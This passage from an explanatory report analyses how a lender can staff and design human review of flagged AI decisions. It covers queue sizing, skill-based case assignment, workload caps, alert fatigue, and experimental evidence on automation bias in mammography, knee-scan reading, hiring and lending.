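A case has to wait with probability B / (S + B), and it waits longer than *t* hours with probability [B / (S + B)] × e^(−(10n − 30)t).

With four reviewers, B is 13.5 and S is 13, so 51% of cases have to wait. Ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, and e^(−10/6) is about 0.19, so 9.6% of cases wait longer than ten minutes. The last column of the table also includes the time taken by the review and shows how many cases have no decision 29 minutes after the software flagged them.

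| Reviewers on duty | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait | Cases waiting over 10 minutes | Cases undecided after 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 3.1 minutes | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.7 minutes | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 50% | 0.2 minutes | Under 0.1% | 0.8% |

With four reviewers, about 29 of the day's 300 flagged cases would go to the team leader at the ten-minute mark, giving her nearly three hours of reviewing. With five, she would get two or three cases. The fifth reviewer would also cut the number of undecided cases from about eight a day to three. A sixth would hardly help, because in most of the remaining cases the review alone takes too long.

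The five reviewers in the table are idle 40% of the time, which is why one is usually free when a case arrives. If a manager fills that time with other work, the reviewers must be able to drop it at once.

### Bursts and absences

The assumption that cases arrive steadily and independently is the most doubtful of the four, because one fault can produce many flags at once. Suppose a large employer changes its payslip format and the software flags 60 applications in an hour instead of 30. Five reviewers can handle 50, so about ten cases are waiting at the end of the hour. A new case then waits 12 minutes, and the team needs another half hour to catch up. With four reviewers, 20 cases are waiting, a new case waits 30 minutes, and the backlog takes two hours to clear.

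Larger surges happen. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to applications drafted with AI. If the lender's flags rose by the same factor, five reviewers would fall another 31 cases behind every hour.

When several flags share a cause, such as a new payslip format, the software should send them all to the same reviewer. Once she understands the format, she may need only a minute for each remaining flag.

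If one of five reviewers goes home ill, the share of cases waiting over ten minutes also rises, from 0.8% to 9.6%. If one of four goes home, the remaining three can't keep up. The lender therefore needs five people at their desks, including at lunchtime, which means employing more than five.

The fourth assumption also fails if the lender releases flagged refusals at 10:30, because unread cases then leave the queue. The lender should therefore count expired cases as well as waiting ones.

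### Shared queue or named assignment

The table is for a shared queue, where the next free reviewer takes the next case. The lender could instead assign each case to a named reviewer as soon as it arrives. If the software assigned cases at random among five reviewers, each would have a separate queue and get six cases an hour. By the same formula, with one reviewer and six arrivals an hour, 31% of cases would wait over ten minutes, compared with 0.8% in the shared queue. The waits would be longer because cases would pile up for one reviewer while another had nothing to do.

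Reviewers who choose their own cases from a shared queue, however, can leave the difficult ones to others. The lender can avoid both problems by keeping the shared queue and having the software assign the next case by name to each reviewer who becomes free. Waiting times stay the same as in a shared queue, and each reviewer is responsible for a case from the moment she gets it.

Assigning each case early to a named reviewer makes more sense in a benefits office, where a file may stay open for a week. A few hours in a queue matter little there, and a second official would have to read the file from the beginning.

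Specialist teams also split the queue. Suppose a third of the flagged applicants are self-employed, two of the five reviewers handle only those cases, and the other three handle the rest. About 8% of cases would then wait over ten minutes, ten times as many as in a single queue. The specialists would have to be much better at their cases to make up for that. A wiser arrangement would give them first choice of those cases and let the other reviewers step in when the wait gets long.

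### Assigning cases by skill

When assigning each case, an algorithm can weigh reviewers' skill against their workload. Without a limit on workload, a learning-to-defer algorithm would send every case to the best reviewer. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset for research on learning to defer, includes its own baselines because no existing method accounted for individual reviewers' workload limits.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for dividing cases between an AI system and human analysts with limited workloads. One model estimates how likely the system is to be right about a case, and another estimates the same for each analyst. A solver then searches for the assignment of a whole batch of cases that gives the most expected correct decisions while keeping each analyst within her limit. The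 method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what most firms have. It applies the workload limits when it assigns cases, so a firm doesn't have to retrain it when someone is on holiday.

They tested it on a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts reviewed the applications that an alert model flagged. The six scenarios differed in how many applications the model flagged and how much a missed fraud counted relative to a wrongly rejected customer. The method reduced the total weighted error by 8.4% on average. In one typical scenario, with a missed fraud counted as 1, the weighted error per 100 cases was 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 when each case went to the best analyst who still had room, and 3.40 with the new method.

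That is a modest gain, and the analysts were simulated, so they didn't get tired or resent their caseload. The two non-random methods also predicted the analysts' errors in different ways, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much planning a whole batch helps. When missed fraud was most costly, the models ranked the analysts' chances of being right no better than chance, and in one of those two scenarios the method did no better than random assignment.

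Newer methods learn each reviewer's strengths during use. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, give each reviewer, whether a person or a model, a fixed share of the cases. They prove that the best policy subtracts a penalty from each reviewer's expected accuracy and assigns the case to the reviewer with the highest result. The penalty is larger for reviewers in greater demand, and their algorithm raises it whenever a reviewer gets more than the fixed share.

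The best reviewer should take the cases where she most outperforms the others, even if she is better at every type of case. Suppose a senior reviewer catches 90% of errors in self-employed applicants' files and 80% in employees' files, while a junior catches 50% and 75%. If each can take only one type, with ten errors in each, together they catch an average of 16.5 errors when the senior takes the self-employed applicants' files and 13 when the junior does.

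Wu and colleagues compared their learned policies with random assignment at the same workloads, using medical images, bank marketing data, exam questions and noisy photographs. In the photograph test, one of the two participants was a human annotator. The policies made fewer errors in every test, but they received the correct answer immediately after each decision, which a lender rarely does. Planning 100 cases at a time improved the results slightly, but the lender can't do this because it would need more than three hours to collect 100 flagged cases.

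Reviewers' skills also change. One test in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* uses simulated experts whose accuracy drifts between perfect and no better than random guessing, although few real reviewers vary that much.

Assigning cases by skill can also be unfair to the reviewers. Alves and colleagues warn that if the best analyst gets the hardest cases, her measured performance will fall, and her employer may hold that against her. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly assigned cases and judging performance on those. The results would also show whether anyone's skills have changed.

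### Flagging fewer cases when the queue is long

The lender's rule for when a review is worthwhile includes €5 for the reviewer's time but nothing for the delay to other cases. Reviewing an average flagged case, which has a 24% chance of being wrong, gains about €148. If adding a case to the queue creates a one-in-ten chance that an average flagged case will expire unread, the delay costs about €15 on average. The chance of error needed to justify a review then rises from 3.5% to 5.5%. If adding the case makes it certain that an average flagged case will expire unread, the threshold rises to 24%.

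Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, which also has random arrivals and exponential review times, the best threshold rises as the backlog grows. It falls when the AI system becomes less reliable, if the added risk outweighs the added congestion. They also show that changing the threshold is not enough when the cases that people must review for safety exceed what the team can handle on average. The firm then has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

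One paper simulated a content-moderation team with five reviewers. The average cost was 58.4 with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with one that responded to the queue, and 26.1 with one that also responded to the system's reliability. Responding to the queue therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction. But the fixed threshold was a weak baseline, because it left the five reviewers with an average of only 0.22 tasks between them. They were idle almost all the time while 41% of outcomes counted as severe errors. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers at 1.2 each can handle only six.

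*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a system whose confidence is initially of unknown reliability. The system receives the correct answer only for questions it sends to an expert, and only once the expert has reached them in the queue. If it relied on simple averages, a few lucky results could make it stop sending that type of question for good. The method therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence plausibly allows, so the system keeps sending questions until it has enough answers.

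Tests of the method used small language models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. The confidence signal was how many of 20 repeated answers agreed. On the medical questions, this signal was nearly useless, and even when all 20 answers agreed, the better model was right only 79% of the time. Treating the signal as a true probability there led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the method. On the mathematics problems, where the signal was informative, this simpler approach was competitive. The experts in these tests were always right, so the results don't show what happens when a long queue makes them careless.

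The algorithm in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) also sets the order in which people review posts, so its decisions determine how long feedback takes to arrive.

A threshold that depends on the length of the queue is efficient but hard to defend to an applicant. Two people with identical files could get different treatment because one applied at 10:00 and the other during the afternoon rush. The lender would do better to hold flagged cases a little longer when the queue is long, and raise the threshold only when that fails.

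### Limits on reviewers' workload

Reid and colleagues propose a control that requires no learning. An organisation limits each reviewer's workload to what they can sustain, with separate limits for different levels of risk. It tracks measures such as the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and how often reviewers catch planted errors. If the workload exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the system, pause its low-priority AI agents or add reviewers.

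The lender could write a short plan based on how many cases are waiting. Five reviewers finish about eight cases in ten minutes, so a ninth waiting case will probably miss the ten-minute target. The software could then call in a sixth reviewer from other work. If the queue kept growing, the lender would score new applications more slowly, and if it reached 20 cases, the lender would stop scoring until the team caught up. Counting the waiting cases gives an earlier warning than tracking the age of the oldest one, because by the time that case is ten minutes old, the lender has already missed the target.

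Naito proposes that institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices and scientific journals, cap the total load that enters review. Software would measure the load by counting features such as pages, claims and references, because a submission with 50 claims takes far longer to examine than one with three. The preprint server arXiv adopted a simpler cap in 2026, limiting each person to two submissions a month.

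The argument for a cap is that hiring can't keep up with compound growth. If the lender's flags grew by 30% a year, they would exceed the capacity of five reviewers in just under two years, and doubling the team would delay that by only 2.6 years. This is less worrying for a lender than for a patent office, since a lender that processes more loans can usually pay for more reviewers. Counting documents instead of cases would still help the lender, because a file with two years of business accounts takes a very different amount of work to review than one with three payslips.

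None of these proposals includes a trial with real reviewers. Reid and colleagues give no test results for their thresholds. Naito simulated the cap with assumed growth rates and found that it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if the cap's effect on the load faded within about six years. The lender can still adopt a workload limit before any trial, because the queue calculation already shows what happens without a limit. The right limit, the number of cases a person can read in a day before she starts to miss errors, is still unknown.

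### Alert overload in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with too many flags for decades. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. In this field, an "override" means the doctor dismisses the warning and prescribes the drug anyway. At the lender, the equivalent would be a reviewer who ignores the review signal and lets the refusal stand.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Fourteen years later, a review by Poly and colleagues found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, so better software had apparently not solved the problem.

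Doctors can have a high override rate without being careless, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. Poly and colleagues found studies in which experts judged every override appropriate, and one in which they judged only 29% appropriate. The lender's reviewers should let the output stand in about 76% of flagged cases, because it is correct in that share of them.

There is better evidence that the number of alerts matters. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined reminders to primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may differ from others, but the result fits the decline that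 Anthropic found among its testers.

If the lender doubled the number of flags by adding cases that are nearly always decided correctly, it could catch fewer errors even if it hired enough reviewers to keep the queue short. Repeated flags are the easiest to remove. A reviewer who has already checked why a payslip doesn't match the stated salary shouldn't get the same flag again when the applicant corrects her postcode.

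### What speed targets do to reviewers

The queue formula assumes that reviewers work at the same pace however many cases are waiting. But people under pressure hurry, which shortens the queue but may reduce review quality. Naito cites research on US patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners had become more senior, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

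Speed targets can also do good. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the English rule that emergency departments should treat patients within four hours. The rule shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, and deaths among them fell by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients, partly to meet the deadline. The researchers think the shorter waits saved the lives, since delay is dangerous in an emergency.

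A loan file is more like a patent application. Waiting 20 minutes does the applicant no harm as long as the reviewer decides before the message goes out, but a reviewer who doesn't read the start date will miss the nine months' pay. If the lender told its reviewers to finish every case in six minutes, the current average, over a third of reviews would exceed the limit, and these are probably the difficult ones. Reviewers could meet the limit most quickly by agreeing with the system. The lender should instead set a target for how long cases wait to be opened, which managers can control through staffing, and let reviewers take as long as the decision window allows.

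## How well reviewers catch wrong outputs

How much a review achieves depends on two rates. The *reviewer detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs under review that reviewers recognise and correct, and the false override rate is the share of right outputs under review that they make wrong. The lender's rates of 70% and 5% are assumptions. If they hold, its reviewers correct about 50 of the 72 wrong outputs among the day's 300 flagged cases and make about 11 of the 228 right ones wrong.

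Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, since one who overrode every output would catch every error. Experiments in medicine, hiring and lending have produced rates both better and much worse than the lender's.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

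When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated and warns against applying these figures directly to practice. The study also did not test how the radiologists did without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate.

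A newer experiment includes that comparison and uses a real product. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers when reading alone and 39% with the tool. The order of the rounds probably doesn't explain the fall, because any practice or memory from the first round should have made the second easier.

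Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers looked near the missed cancers slightly less often with the tool, at 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This change was small compared with the fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the right place but decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it.

The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, readers were right 39% of the time with the tool and only 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one on which the tool showed three marks with scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the tool, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. The researchers advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers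 may be able to dismiss false alarms.

Less experienced reviewers may find it harder to catch wrong outputs. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

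A missed cancer is like a wrong output that the lender's software does not flag, because nothing warns the person checking in either case. The lender's reviewers might therefore catch far fewer than 70% of the errors in a random sample of unflagged files, which is another reason to have an expert check that sample.

### Half of the errors, but few errors

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes another experiment from 2023, in which 40 clinicians checked knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read the same 200 scans with and without AI, two weeks apart and in random order. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 132 (45.5%) of the 290 errors made with AI, the clinician had been right without it but followed its wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

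In the 8,000 readings with AI, the AI misled clinicians in 1.7% and corrected them in 10.4%, about six times as often. The 45.5% is not the share of the AI's errors that clinicians accepted.

The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of all readings, and the clinician still gave the right answer in about 67% of those (6.1% of all readings), which is a rough estimate of the detection rate. When the AI was right, the clinician was wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.6% of all readings), which is a rough estimate of the false override rate. The detection rate is very close to the lender's assumption, and the false override rate is much lower than assumed.

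These clinicians had a narrow task, saw examples of the AI's errors beforehand and were shown its confidence level beside each diagnosis. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was lowest, although they had been warned not to rely on it in those cases. In interviews afterwards, they denied that it had misled them. A lender therefore can't ask its reviewers how often they defer to the system and expect an accurate answer.

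### When people ignore good advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one, and four of the 12 recommendations were wrong. Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient, from 0 for the worst choices to 1 for the best.

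The clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own, 0.384 with a correct recommendation and 0.299 with a wrong one. Only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant. They would have scored 1 with correct recommendations if they had accepted them all, so they must have rejected most of them. Across all recommendations, correct and wrong, they averaged 0.356, which was no better than on their own. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself.

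One reason for caution is that the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model. The low scores without AI also suggest that ordinary prescribers and the five specialists disagreed about what a good choice was. In practice, a clinician could examine the patient and would have more at stake than the $20 gift card that participants received.

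*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment that is closer to the lender's work. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game in which they could pay back borrowed money. The professionals earned more if a chosen applicant did well.

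One group of professionals decided without AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

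The AI advice still changed the results. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference but not nationality bias, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight by individuals is not enough and that organisations need a system that addresses both human and AI biases.

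Low trust in a system does not protect against its errors if the reviewer is equally likely to distrust right and wrong outputs. A reviewer who followed the lender's system at random 55% of the time would have a detection rate and a false override rate of 45% each. Each day she would correct about 32 of the flagged wrong outputs and override about 103 right ones.

Reviewers can also add their own bias. Gaube and colleagues make this point about oversight in general, citing 2019 work by Green and Chen on the risk scores that US courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

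### Why a person with an AI can trail the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. To compare results on different scales, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the spread of individual results (the standard deviation). On this measure, called Hedges' *g*, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

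People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. For example, if a person scores 60% alone, an AI scores 80% alone and they score 75% together, working with the AI has raised the person's score, but the result is still worse than using the AI alone.

People and AI working together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same screen, kind of participants and level of AI accuracy.

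| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI made their errors independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People working with the AI came close to that limit for birds but were far below it for reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. People were barely better than chance on the hotel reviews and had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

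The same thing can be shown with the two rates. If the system is right in a share *a* of cases, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, then the share of right decisions after review is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review raises accuracy above *a* only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If the lender reviewed all its outputs, *a* would be 0.98, and the detection rate would have to be more than 49 times the false override rate. The lender assumes it is only 14 times as high, so accuracy would fall from 98% to 94.5%. Among flagged cases, *a* is 0.76 and the ratio only has to be just over 3, so review raises accuracy from 76% to 89%.

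When a lender with a working system considers adding a reviewer, the system alone is a better baseline than an unaided person, so the loss of 0.54 is the most relevant result. But in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision on each case after seeing the AI's answer, while the lender's staff see only 5% of outputs, chosen because they are more likely to be wrong. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone was not statistically significant.

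An average also gives all errors in an experiment about the same weight. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten trivial decisions but prevents one disaster would lower average accuracy and might still be well worth having.

The pattern also appears in studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from a much smaller group of experiments, because most did not test the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work. The researchers caution that this is only an association, and that their checks of the agents' work were small.

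### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence that a person and an AI can work well together is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. It assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's findings.

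Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening in the AI group found 29% more cancers and took 44% less reading work. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. The final results, published in January 2026, therefore covered *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one. These include cancers that the readers missed.

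HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than the usual method by more than a preset margin. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out, but the rise in sensitivity was. According to RACGP, Australia's college of general practitioners, screening found 81% of cancers with AI and 74% without it, with false-positive rates of 1.5% and 1.4%.

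Several features may explain why this worked. Every mammogram had at least one human reader. The system saved work by using one reader instead of two for cases with lower AI scores, and it kept two readers where cancer was most likely. The readers were specialists who could find cancers without the AI. The trial tested these features together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

MASAI does not contradict the meta-analyses either, because it compared radiologists with AI support to radiologists without it and never tested the AI alone. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set. If the Swedish radiologists in MASAI also overlooked more of the cancers that their AI missed, the other gains were large enough to make up for it.

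Larger programmes without random assignment had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and about the same proportion of women in each group had to come back for further tests.

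A different arrangement hides the AI's result from the readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Readers can't follow a wrong suggestion they haven't seen, although the AI's result could still sway the discussion.

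### What changes the detection rate

Gaube and colleagues write that catching errors depends on how easy they are to detect, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. The experiments give some idea of how much the first two matter.

**Expertise** in the task helps reviewers catch wrong outputs. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In the knee experiment, doctors without sports medicine training were the most easily misled, though they also gained the most from correct advice. Familiarity with AI is a poor substitute. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed its recommendations 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those who were not familiar with it. The very familiar group was also more confident and chose worse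 treatments. For the lender, someone who knows payslips is probably a better reviewer than someone who knows machine learning. Expertise in the task doesn't guarantee good review, though. The UK readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed more cancers with the tool.

**Rare errors** are harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, says in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people searching for something miss it more often the rarer it is. About 0.4% of women screened in North America have breast cancer, and he notes that removing half of the mammograms from the pile would raise this to only 0.8%. Experiments use far higher rates to save time. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand,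 2024), half of the women in one set had cancer. Participants who see errors often have reason to stay alert, so they may catch a larger share of them than reviewers would in ordinary work. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per coding session, and most of those commands got past them.

The lender's review signals also help here, because errors are about as common among the cases they flag as they were in the experiments. Errors are still rare in the random sample of unflagged files.

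**Independent information** lets a reviewer check the output. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI, including age, income and an interview score, so they could add little except their own preferences. In interviews, some said they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment gave them no details about it. The lender's reviewer is better placed to catch a wrong output because they can open the payslip.

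**Time** is the least well tested of these influences, because none of the experiments above deliberately gave some people less of it. With AI, the clinicians reading knee scans cut their average time from 14 seconds a scan to about 9. Sports medicine experts hardly sped up, while the doctors with no training in it nearly halved their time and were misled most. They may have been misled because they hurried, or hurried because they trusted the AI. Either way, faster review is not evidence of better review. In the UK experiment, readers spent the least time on mammograms the AI had not marked, averaging 25 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for those with four or more marks.

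**Incentives** have had disappointing results. Paying the hiring and lending professionals by results did not persuade them to follow an AI that would have earned them more. BrainFacts mentions a hiring study in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help either. People may not have known which of their decisions were wrong, which would help explain both results. The professionals complained about this and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

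### The lender's 70% and 5%

To test the lender's assumptions, the table shows what would happen to the day's 300 flagged cases if the lender's reviewers had the same rates as the people in two of the experiments.

| Source of the rates | Detection rate | False override rate | Corrected, of 72 wrong outputs | Spoiled, of 228 right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's assumption | 70% | 5% | 50 | 11 |
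| Knee scans, all clinicians | 67% | 0.7% | 48 | 2 |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 33 | 40 |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 14 | 46 |

The mammogram rates are best taken as a warning, because reading a mammogram is different from checking a salary, and it is easier to pick the wrong category on a scale than to get a yes-or-no decision wrong. The 70% is plausible for a case like the misread salary, where the signal includes a reason and the file contains the answer, but less plausible for a borderline case that calls for judgement.

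With the very experienced radiologists' rates, review would create more errors than it removed. It would still gain the lender about €15,000 a day after the cost of the reviewers' time, because the lender counts €1,000 for a wrong output left in place and only €400 for a false override. With the inexperienced radiologists' rates, the lender would lose about €5,800 a day by reviewing the flagged cases.

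Weak reviewers also raise the threshold for flagging a case. At the inexperienced radiologists' rates, a case would need about a 30% chance of being wrong to justify a review, but the average flagged case has only a 24% chance. A lender with reviewers that weak would do better to train them before sending them more files.

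## Designing the review and the power to intervene

The number of errors the lender's reviewers catch will depend on what they see first, what they have to write down, and whether a correction reaches the applicant. The lender controls all three, but most improvements take some of the 30-minute window.

### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who sees "refuse" at the top of the screen reads the payslip with that answer in mind. This is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave the wrong answer in one case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's answer, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those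 who judged it afterwards.

The advantage did not last. When the first group saw the AI's wrong answer and could confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right verdict, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. The difference was not significant. Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer outright, but 67 of the 150 chose "medium", halfway between the AI's answer and the right one. A second experiment with 260 people had a similar result.

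Asking the reviewer for a first judgement therefore does little good if she can then revise it freely. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle any disagreement between the person and the AI. As a cheaper alternative, the lender could keep the reviewer's first judgement unless she can name a fact in the file that she missed.

Experts also shift their assessments towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, they moved on average about halfway from their first assessment to the AI's, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. A reviewer who sees the output at 10:27 is probably easier to sway than one who sees it at 10:06.

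The lender's screen should open with the payslip and the application form, along with the reason for the review signal, and hide the output until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. *First Impressions* (2026) tested the order in which people saw an AI summary and user reviews of a product. The summary swayed their ratings more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Hiding the output works only if the reviewer can't guess it, as she could if the lender flagged only refusals.

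The reviewer has to read the file anyway, so the only extra time is for recording a judgement. But even a small addition can lengthen waits. With five reviewers, one more minute per review would raise the share of cases waiting over ten minutes from 0.8% to about 4%.

### Other prompts that force reflection

Judging a case before seeing the AI's suggestion is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.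 Others immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, with or without a confidence level.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions helped when the AI was wrong, but people who used them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the forcing functions lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%.

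That can still be worthwhile for a lender. If its reviewers' two rates changed by the same amounts, the reviewers would correct about 14 more wrong outputs a day and wrongly change about 11 more right ones. Given what each kind of error costs the lender, it would gain about €9,000 a day. This is only an illustration, because the participants were online workers choosing ingredients.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, though a study with 199 participants could easily have missed a modest difference. The 30-second wait is the easiest to add, and the reviewer loses no time if she uses it to read the file.

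Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. In the meal experiment, too, forcing functions were more helpful to people who enjoy such thinking. Participants also handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so the lender shouldn't choose a screen by asking reviewers which they prefer.

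### Confidence displays

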